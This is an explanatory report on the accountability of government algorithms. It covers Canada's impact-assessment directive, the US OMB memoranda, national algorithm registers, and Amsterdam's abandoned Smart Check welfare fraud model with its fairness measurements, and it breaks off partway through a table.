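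Another proposal would have weakened the directive. The 2023 text told departments to release the source code that the government owned, unless it handled secret data or access-to-information law would exempt it. The Secretariat proposed removing this duty because no other rule required the government to publish code. The change would have made policy consistent, but it would have given up the kind of access to source code that Civio had to go to Spain's Supreme Court to get.

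### What the published assessments contain

By August 2024, Canada's employment and transport agencies, its veterans department and the federal police had all assessed systems, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). This is a wide range of agencies, but they may not have assessed every system they should have. Canada now also has a public AI register, so anyone who finds a decision-making system there that has no published assessment can ask why.

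The assessments can lack detail. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. That assessment began with subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and gave officials no room to explain their answers. It also didn't describe how the designers had trained the model or expected it to behave. The paper concluded that policymakers couldn't use the assessment to hold the designers liable or to recommend real improvements.

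The new text boxes address part of this criticism. An official who claims that the stakes are low may now have to write down a reason, which a reviewer or journalist can dispute. But the official can still give an uninformative answer. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register, notes that the value of impact assessments depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries out the assessments. A Canadian department has a fairly weak incentive to be thorough and a fairly strong one to get a low score, since a low score means it has less to do.

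Fear of embarrassment is probably the strongest reason to answer an assessment honestly. Assessments are public, so the answers will be easy to quote if a system later goes wrong. In the Robodebt case, it took a Royal Commission to establish what officials had told each other, which a published form with a false answer would have revealed much sooner.

### The American memoranda

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, under President Biden, and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025, under President Trump. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a study of nuclear licensing, notes that the new memorandum kept the main requirements of the old one, including human oversight, impact assessments and continuous monitoring.

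| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with extra duties | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to notify people affected | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | Not among the minimum practices |
| Deadline for existing systems | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
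| Who can waive a practice | The agency's own chief AI officer | The agency's own chief AI officer |

AI is high-impact under the new memorandum if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant legal, material or safety effect. This is narrower than the Canadian test, which covers any system that assists an official's judgement. A welfare agency could argue that a fraud score isn't a principal basis for a decision because inspectors also consider several other things. The Dutch tax authority could have made this argument about its childcare model, since employees examined every claim the model selected.

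That argument is harder to make because both memoranda list uses of AI that agencies should presume need extra oversight if the AI significantly influences a decision. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of federal grant announcements, mentions government benefits, housing, immigration and law enforcement among them. An agency that buys a high-impact system must assess the cost and the possible effects on civil rights, test the system before using it, monitor it afterwards and consult affected members of the public.

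The American rules apply only to AI and exclude programs that follow only human-written rules, so they would not have covered Robodebt. Canada's directive might have covered it, at least if somebody had noticed that the law did not provide for income averaging.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system after concluding, in writing, that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB but doesn't need approval from anyone outside the agency. Canada is stricter, because a department seeking an exception must apply to a government-wide board. Some flexibility is sensible, since an agency may need to keep a safety system running while it completes the paperwork. But the phrase "critical operations" is very broad, and an official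 who works for the agency is likely to interpret it generously.

### How much the American inventories reveal

The best public evidence on how agencies use AI comes from their inventories, which list and describe each use. An executive order of December 2020 first required the inventories, and Congress wrote that requirement into law two years later. They therefore have a firmer legal basis than the minimum practices, which are set out only in the memoranda.

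An inventory is a poor substitute for the duty of notice that M-25-21 dropped. Immigrants can't contest an AI system that helped to refuse their applications unless they know about it, and an inventory lists uses of AI without identifying the individual cases they affected.

The inventories also share a weakness with Canada's assessments: agencies describe their own systems. A complete entry is some evidence that an agency has thought about the rules, but it doesn't establish that the testing was good or that the agency classified the system correctly. The Dutch auditors worried about an incentive to underrate risk, and American agencies have it too, because the minimum practices apply only to high-impact systems.

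The memoranda also do not cover much of the American welfare state, because states run many benefits with federal money and the memoranda bind only federal agencies. *One Bad NOFO?* examined whether agencies attached conditions on AI to the grants they announced, and found few restrictions on the recipients. A state could in principle use federal money to buy a system that a federal agency would have to test and monitor.

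### Quick to write and quick to undo

The best argument for these rules is that a government can introduce them quickly. Canada had working rules in 2019, while Australia was still preparing its legal framework at the end of 2026. Officials can also fix mistakes without waiting for a parliament, as Canada did when it required departments to publish assessments before launch. A law containing 106 questions and a scoring formula would be very hard to keep up to date.

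For the same reason, a government can easily weaken its own rules. The American duty to notify people lasted about a year, and removing it did not require Congress's approval.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, needs a forum that is separate from the actor and can judge it. In Canada, the head of a department is responsible both for following the directive and for monitoring compliance. The Treasury Board, which is above the department, can impose consequences and must approve Level IV systems, but its members are ministers in the same government. Ministers who are counting on savings, as ministers were with Robodebt, are poorly placed to decide whether a system is too risky.

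Outsiders can still use the rules. The Auditor General could check whether departments have followed the directive, because the office is exempt only for its own systems. A claimant's lawyer could point to a missing assessment as a sign of carelessness. But a claimant has a much weaker case when relying on an internal instruction than on a law. The campaigners who defeated SyRI, for example, could rely on a right to private life that the Dutch government had no power to waive.

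A legislature could keep most of the benefits of the Canadian model by putting the basic duties into law and leaving the questionnaire to officials. The law would require a published assessment and an independent review before an agency uses a system to make decisions about people, and courts could set aside decisions made without taking these steps. Agencies would probably complain about delays, and some would write their assessments mainly to satisfy their lawyers. The European Union has nevertheless moved partly in this direction, with a law that will require many public bodies to assess the effect of high-risk AI on fundamental rights before they use it.

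## Public registers of government algorithms

A Canadian impact assessment describes a single system, so it mainly helps people who already know that the system exists. An algorithm register is supposed to cover all of an authority's systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first registers in September 2020, and many other governments followed. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites one count of 69 active registers and similar collections worldwide in 2024, and another of 34 registers in the European Union.

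National registers are still fairly rare. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three of the countries required agencies to list their uses of AI, and another ten kept voluntary lists.

### What a typical entry contains

Under the Dutch national standard, an official fills in four sections for each entry. The first covers general information, such as the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. The second covers responsible use, such as the legal basis and the risks. The third explains how the system works, including what data it uses and whether it is self-learning. The fourth gives facts about the entry itself.

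The standard has no separate field for training data, so an entry for a fraud model can describe the data it uses about current claimants but omit the past cases it was trained on. In the childcare benefits scandal, Toeslagen added a nationality indicator to its model because of past inspections. A voluntary standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, requires a description of the training data and includes a question about how people can object to a decision.

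Das and Guha compared 16 registers and international collections in mid-2026, which together held 8,368 records from 72 countries. They looked for 23 kinds of information. The table covers some of these and shows how many of the 16 had a field for each.

| Field | Number with this field |
|---|---|
| System name | 16 |
| Responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
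| Stage, such as pilot or in use | 14 |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

The fields that registers include least often are the ones people would most need to challenge a decision. But adding fields doesn't guarantee that agencies will fill them in. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but its fields are on average only 55% complete. Argentina's register covers five and is 100% complete, which is easy with such a short form.

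### The Dutch register

The Dutch government launched its national Algorithm Register in December 2022, partly because members of parliament had asked for a register. It focuses on "impactful" algorithms, including high-risk AI. The register defines an algorithm as any set of rules that a computer follows automatically, so a simple formula like Robodebt's could count as one.

Ministries sort their algorithms into high-risk AI, other impactful algorithms, and those they publish for other reasons. The economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) counted two, ten and nine respectively. A large total can therefore include many systems that the ministry doesn't consider impactful.

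The Dutch data protection authority coordinates the supervision of algorithms, but no law specifically requires organisations to list theirs on the public register. In September 2025 the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) told parliament that it did not yet consider such a requirement appropriate. It relied instead on ministries' promises to register their high-risk AI by the end of that year, and on annual progress reports. It also asked the government's internal auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries.

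Political pressure has had some effect. The register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,306 that December, and Das and Guha counted 1,507 in mid-2026. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 513 participating organisations in June.

It is much harder to tell how many systems are missing from the register. In 2023 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it did not know how many high-risk algorithms it was using. The campaign group Open State (2024) estimated that organisations had published only 2% of impactful government algorithms after two years. With 675 entries at the time, that implies a total of up to about 34,000. If this total is right, the register still covers less than 5% of impactful algorithms. But the estimate is very uncertain, since nobody has a complete list to check it against.

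The tax authority's figures are firmer. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the authority had 84 impactful algorithms in 2025. It had dealt with 39 of them, publishing 35 entries because some were grouped together. Toeslagen, the benefits department behind the childcare scandal, planned to register its algorithms only in 2026, and it is hard to see why it should be among the last.

The government has also given ministries and their agencies until the end of 2026 to register the tools that select people for checks. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament, allows them to withhold details that fraudsters could exploit, such as selection criteria. The government made the same argument about SyRI. This exemption may make the entries for the most controversial systems the least informative.

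### The British and Canadian registers

The United Kingdom introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a two-tier form, with a plain-language summary for the public and a longer account for experts. The Government Digital Service runs the scheme. Its policy on scope and exemptions was last updated in December 2024, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025).

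Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools they had identified as in scope that March. This is an achievement, but the departments themselves decided which tools were in scope, and the target excluded their associated public bodies. *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* also limits the term "algorithmic tool" to products that use complex algorithms, so a department could argue that the term doesn't cover a tool that divides someone's annual income by 26.

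The British collection had 133 records in mid-2026, less than a tenth of the Dutch total. The Dutch register includes entries from municipalities and many other bodies, so the figures don't show that the British government is more secretive. The British duty to publish records is a government policy. A 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions, cited by Peljto and colleagues, found that none had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards.

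Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 44% of the systems were still in development and 39% were in use. Departments interpret the central rules differently and their entries vary widely, which suggests nobody strictly enforces a common standard.

### What a claimant could learn from one entry

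The Canadian department that handles unemployment insurance has registered a machine learning system called Employment Insurance ML Workload, whose purpose is "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change".

Suppose the department refuses a seasonal worker's claim because she worked too few hours. Her former employer then sends in corrected records, and she expects the department to recalculate her claim. The model might predict that the correction won't make any difference.

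She would learn from the register that the system exists and which department is responsible for it. Otherwise, she might never suspect that software had played any part in her case. The register also has fields for who uses a system, whether it is in operation, who built it and which collections of personal information it draws on. She or a lawyer could then ask the department for documents about the system by name.

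Like the American inventories, the register doesn't identify individual cases, so she can't learn whether the model assessed her own file. The Canadian form also has no field for risks, legal basis, external evaluation or appeals. Unless the department volunteers the information elsewhere in the entry, she won't learn how often the model is wrong or whether an official rechecks the cases it sets aside. A wrong prediction only delays her case if officials eventually recalculate every case and use the model just to decide the order, but she could lose the benefit if they skip the cases it sets aside.

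### What is missing from the Canadian and German lists

*Bureaucratic Silences* examined all 409 Canadian entries. The researchers counted the answers in each field, then read the descriptions for what they revealed about data, office procedures, officials' discretion and uncertainty. They studied only what departments had written, so their findings are about disclosure, not how well the systems work.

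The entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some indicated uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment, but many listed no limitations, even for tasks such as classification, where errors are inevitable. About a quarter didn't specify what data the system used.

The register's entries described discretion particularly poorly. The border agency's SSAName3 flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it automatically triggers a search.

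The study's best-known figure is that 86% of the systems are for internal use. This describes who operates the software, not whom it affects. Many entries are office tools for translation, search or summaries, but a risk score that only inspectors see also counts as internal, and it can determine whose claim they investigate.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, the immigration department's visa-processing tool. The department may have listed it under another name or decided that it didn't qualify. Either way, an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news would find nothing by searching for that name.

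Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for one into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms. MaKI is a government catalogue of AI in public administration that agencies contribute to voluntarily. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems. Plattform Lernende Systeme mainly presents research and industrial projects, and listed 1,305 of them. The researchers marked each item on the checklist as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, missing or impossible to check from outside.

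Both platforms covered basic facts fairly well but risks badly. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were blank for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given. Neither platform let readers comment on individual entries, so someone who noticed a mistake had no obvious way to report it there. The researchers also found no systems from the federal criminal police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

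The checklist gives every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. It is also a little unfair to Plattform Lernende Systeme, which was not set up to monitor government. The criticism of MaKI is more serious, because MaKI presents itself as the transparency register for the federal administration.

Comparing two lists of the same country's systems is another way to look for gaps. Das and Guha matched the Dutch register against 168 Dutch records in Public Sector Tech Watch, an international collection, and could confirm only nine systems in both. For Britain they confirmed six, from lists of 133 and 135. Some systems probably appear in both under different names, and the international collection includes many more pilots. Even so, a journalist who relied on one list would probably miss many systems.

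### How many countries require disclosure

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries with local researchers, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Only 18% of the countries, or about 24, required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems, the weakest result for any policy area in the index. But 58% had some kind of framework on the transparency of AI in general, so many governments have called for openness about AI without requiring it about their own systems.

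The 18% figure may overstate how much the public can see. The index names the Netherlands as a notable example and wrongly describes its register as an inventory of all government algorithms. The legal duty that the index cites comes from the Dutch law on access to government information and is not a duty to register algorithms.

Since February 2025, Australia has instead required each federal agency to publish its own statement about its use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or not very informative. A central register would at least solve the first problem.

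### Whether registers improve accountability

One argument for registers is that people can't question a system they haven't heard of. Journalists had to know about Rotterdam's welfare model, for example, before they could investigate it. A register gives reporters, auditors and members of parliament a list to work from. It also lets them look for patterns across entries, such as Microsoft supplying 46 of the Canadian systems.

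A register can also expose a government's failure to follow its own rules. An independent Canadian register, compiled by researchers at Western University, covered 303 automated tools, and a study found published government assessments for only 4% of them. Some of the tools may not have needed an assessment, but the gap is large enough to justify asking each department for an explanation.

Critics reply that governments choose what to list. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, whose work Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that the first registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They warned of "ethics theater", a visible but empty measure that gives people a false sense of oversight. For example, a minister questioned about a secret fraud model could point to a register that lists mostly chatbots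 and parking tools.

Registers may not reach many people. The Dutch register had about 400 visitors a week in 2023. This wouldn't matter much if the visitors included the right journalists and regulators, but Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups told the researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use to them. Only 5% of the entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

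A register alone does not provide accountability in Bovens's sense. It could do much more if a parliament or audit office regularly compared it with the algorithms agencies were using, and if agencies had to justify blank fields, as a survey of European registers recommends.

Claimants would probably benefit more from a letter saying that an algorithm was used in their case than from a register. In 2025 Dutch members of parliament asked the government to tell people whenever automated risk selection had contributed to a decision about them, and to explain how to object. By July 2026 the government had agreed to provide general information in the register and in privacy statements, but was still waiting for research before deciding on individual notices.

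### How record-keeping changes behaviour

Registers can also affect the officials who fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen found that registering an algorithm made Dutch civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". An official who can't fill in the legal basis field has found a serious problem, even if the public never reads the entry.

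The effects aren't always so helpful. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's 1993 theory. Agre argued that before computers can track an activity, an organisation has to divide it into recordable units and then get people to work in those units. Chappidi and colleagues use "accountability capture" to describe an organisation changing its work in similar ways to produce records for overseers.

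Suppose a benefits office requires caseworkers to record why they override a risk score, and the form offers four reasons. A caseworker who thinks a claimant misunderstood a question may find that none fits. She can pick the nearest one, which makes the record misleading, or accept the score to avoid the trouble. An auditor who later sees neat categories and few overrides might conclude that the score was working well.

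Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. One respondent said colleagues had become more serious about documentation. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people altering large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

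The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, worked in sectors such as commerce and finance, and mostly had no more than five years' experience. The survey can't establish how common such behaviour is in government, but public agencies have similar incentives. Officials can also be tempted to underrate a system's risk to keep it off a register that covers only impactful algorithms, and an official who expects journalists to read an entry has a reason to keep it vague. To catch either problem, auditors would need to examine some unregistered systems as well as the published entries.

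## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

In the spring of 2023, Amsterdam entered a model called Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register and prepared to try it on welfare applicants. The city had worked on it for about four years, tested it for bias, and given journalists its code and documents. It abandoned the model that November, after a pilot in which Smart Check was neither fair by the city's own measure nor better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

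### Rotterdam's earlier model

Amsterdam had an example to avoid in nearby Rotterdam, which ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 with a model built with the consultancy Accenture. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person, into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 a year. Some investigators visited people's homes, and recipients could lose their benefits over small mistakes.

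Rotterdam's model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code from the city. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but accidentally left them in the source code of some charts it sent to the journalists.

The journalists tested the model by making two copies of the training data, changing everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and leaving the other facts alone. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall into the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to fall into that group as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed everyone to a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when everyone was a single Dutch man.

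The model also wasn't very accurate. By Rotterdam's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. Random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, which suggests roughly two-thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong. Age affected the score more than anything else, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27.

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. External auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city's code included a test for bias, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

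The journalists could not find out whether flagged women had broken the rules as often as flagged men, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations. They could show that being a woman raised someone's score, but not which groups the model wrongly flagged most often. Amsterdam later gave them the figures to answer that question about its own model.

### The design of Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and applicants may have to wait longer for their money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

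Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that scores each fact about a person separately and adds up the results, so an official can see what raised the person's total score. It used 15 facts, such as whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of their assets and how many addresses they had on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, a possible proxy for ethnic background.

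The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee then checked whether the application needed investigation, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, one of the groups the city consulted, warned that historical data contain historical biases. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

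The past investigations were also unusual cases. More than half of them carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. A model trained on them might therefore predict problems in far too many ordinary applications.

### Approval from experts and opposition from recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights and drew on the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework for examining algorithms.

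The people Smart Check would affect were much more critical of it. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about it in the autumn of 2021. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

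Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the 3% figure raises a serious statistical objection. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a fairly good model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag 121 people, of whom 97, or about four in five, would be innocent. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and that its caseworkers already screened everyone.

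The city went ahead despite the letter. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) described the council's input as valuable, even though the council had asked the city to stop. Members of Amsterdam's elected city council learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it.

### Four measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure whether a model treats groups equally. Lighthouse Reports used four of them to compare how the first version of Smart Check treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

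| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | Rightly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Equal selection rates mean that the model flags the same proportion of each group, whether or not the flags are right. New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software also compare selection rates, using an "impact ratio". Equal precision means that flags are equally likely to be right in every group. Equal false positive rates mean that people who have done nothing wrong are equally likely to be flagged, whatever their group.

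Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on precision because the model was wrong more often when it flagged them. Someone could therefore have cited at least one measure as evidence that the model was biased against either group.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought precision focused too much on efficiency and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups.

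This is a reasonable aim, but the measure has a flaw. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones in these data were worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have been fair by the city's measure, but it would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and only 28% of the Dutch ones. The problem shrinks when few applications in either group are worth investigating, as is probably the case among ordinary applications.

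### The first test and the attempt to remove the bias

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

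Leaving out nationality had therefore not prevented bias by nationality, because other facts can stand in for it. For example, recent immigrants might have moved house more often and so have more addresses on file.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. But their bias was smaller overall, so using Smart Check would have increased the bias.

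The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. The team could count each non-Western problem case as five-sixths of a case and each non-Western clean case as one and a quarter, so that each type adds up to 50. Swapping these weights for Western applicants would also give 50 of each, and the model would learn from data in which both groups had problems equally often.

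With real weights instead of these invented ones, the difference in false positives between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning took the results as a sign that the project could continue.

But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and the gap between parents and other applicants widened. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

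Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems, pointed out that treating migrants fairly on average doesn't guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Testing each combination soon becomes impractical, because the groups get too small for reliable results.

### Why the measures conflict

The reweighting also widened the gap in precision because it reduced wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants. Flags on this group had already been correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants.

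Part of this problem is mathematical. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who was among the experts who reviewed Lighthouse's Rotterdam experiment, derived an equation that connects the measures:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the proportion of a group whose applications contain errors. PPV is the positive predictive value, another name for precision. FNR is the false negative rate, the proportion of errors the model misses.

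Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have errors in their applications. In both groups, the model misses 40% of the errors, and 60% of its flags are right. The results for 1,000 people in each group are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with errors | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found | 180 | 60 |
| People flagged | 300 | 100 |
| People wrongly flagged | 120 | 40 |
| People without errors | 700 | 900 |
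| **False positive rate** | **120 ÷ 700 = 17.1%** | **40 ÷ 900 = 4.4%** |

The model is equally precise for both groups and equally good at finding errors. But among people who have done nothing wrong, those in group A are almost four times as likely to be investigated as those in group B. Amsterdam's measure doesn't avoid the problem, because the model wrongly flags 12% of everyone in group A and 4% of everyone in group B.

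The city could equalise the false positive rates, but the model would then be less precise or find fewer errors. If the city raised group B's rate to 17.1% and the model still found 60 errors there, it would wrongly flag 154 people and its precision for the group would fall to 28%. If the city lowered group A's rate to 4.4% and kept precision at 60%, the model would find only 47 of that group's 300 errors.

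The conflict disappears if both groups have errors equally often, or if the model makes no mistakes. Otherwise, no model can close all the gaps, but a better one can narrow several at once. The equation therefore doesn't support Lighthouse's suggestion that every improvement on one measure must make another worse.

COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, caused the same dispute. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS defended it using other measures, including precision. Both sides could be right about the numbers and still disagree about which measures mattered.

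### The live pilot

In mid-2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, investigators could act on what they found.

Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were barely more likely to be right than the caseworkers', despite the 20% advantage it had shown in internal tests.

The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be than non-Dutch ones. The city had found the same biases in its caseworkers.

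The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained on files in which more than half of the people had a problem, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. Chance would be a less convincing explanation if there were many more false positives.

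The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because published accounts conflict. In the account published by the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the city knew that Smart Check was biased but not whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

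The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the testing work?

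Amsterdam did most of what critics had wanted other governments to do. It chose a model that people could inspect, decided in advance how to judge it, and stopped the project when the model failed. It did so without a lawsuit or a scandal like the one over childcare benefits, which had brought down a government. The city spent half a million euros and found a problem that might otherwise have affected thousands of people.

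Amsterdam also let outsiders check its work. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement the first of its kind, to the group's knowledge. It requires some trust, since officials could in theory have altered the figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. But it is much better than what Rotterdam offered, and other agencies could copy it.

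Tests before the pilot wrongly indicated that the model was fair and more accurate than caseworkers. The city discovered this only by using the model on people who needed money, some of whom were presumably investigated for no good reason. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop more than a year earlier, partly because it feared discrimination.

Amsterdam has also been slow to correct the public record. In the Algorithm Register, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the model.

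Stopping the pilot did not address the caseworkers' bias either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the move "a decision to go back to the analog process". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. The delay is disappointing because caseworkers still decide whom to investigate, and their bias was one of the project's most useful findings.

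### The case against predicting people's conduct

De Zwart thought better testing would not have saved Smart Check. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool for responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make the most developed argument of this kind. "Predictive optimization" is their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS and a tool for predicting child maltreatment. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. The table's last column covers how well each flaw fits Smart Check.

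| Flaw | Example from the paper | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| A correct prediction can lead to a poor decision | A student may be likely to drop out only because of a move to another city | Weak fit: it makes sense to investigate a likely error |
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes | Good fit: subjective labels stood in for real errors |
| Training data differ from real cases | Some courts used a tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Good fit: problems were far more common in the training data |
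| Individual outcomes are hard to predict | A sepsis warning tool performed much worse in hospitals than its maker had claimed | Good fit: it was no better than caseworkers |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Oregon dropped a child welfare tool over concerns about racial bias | Good fit: reweighting didn't produce lasting fairness |
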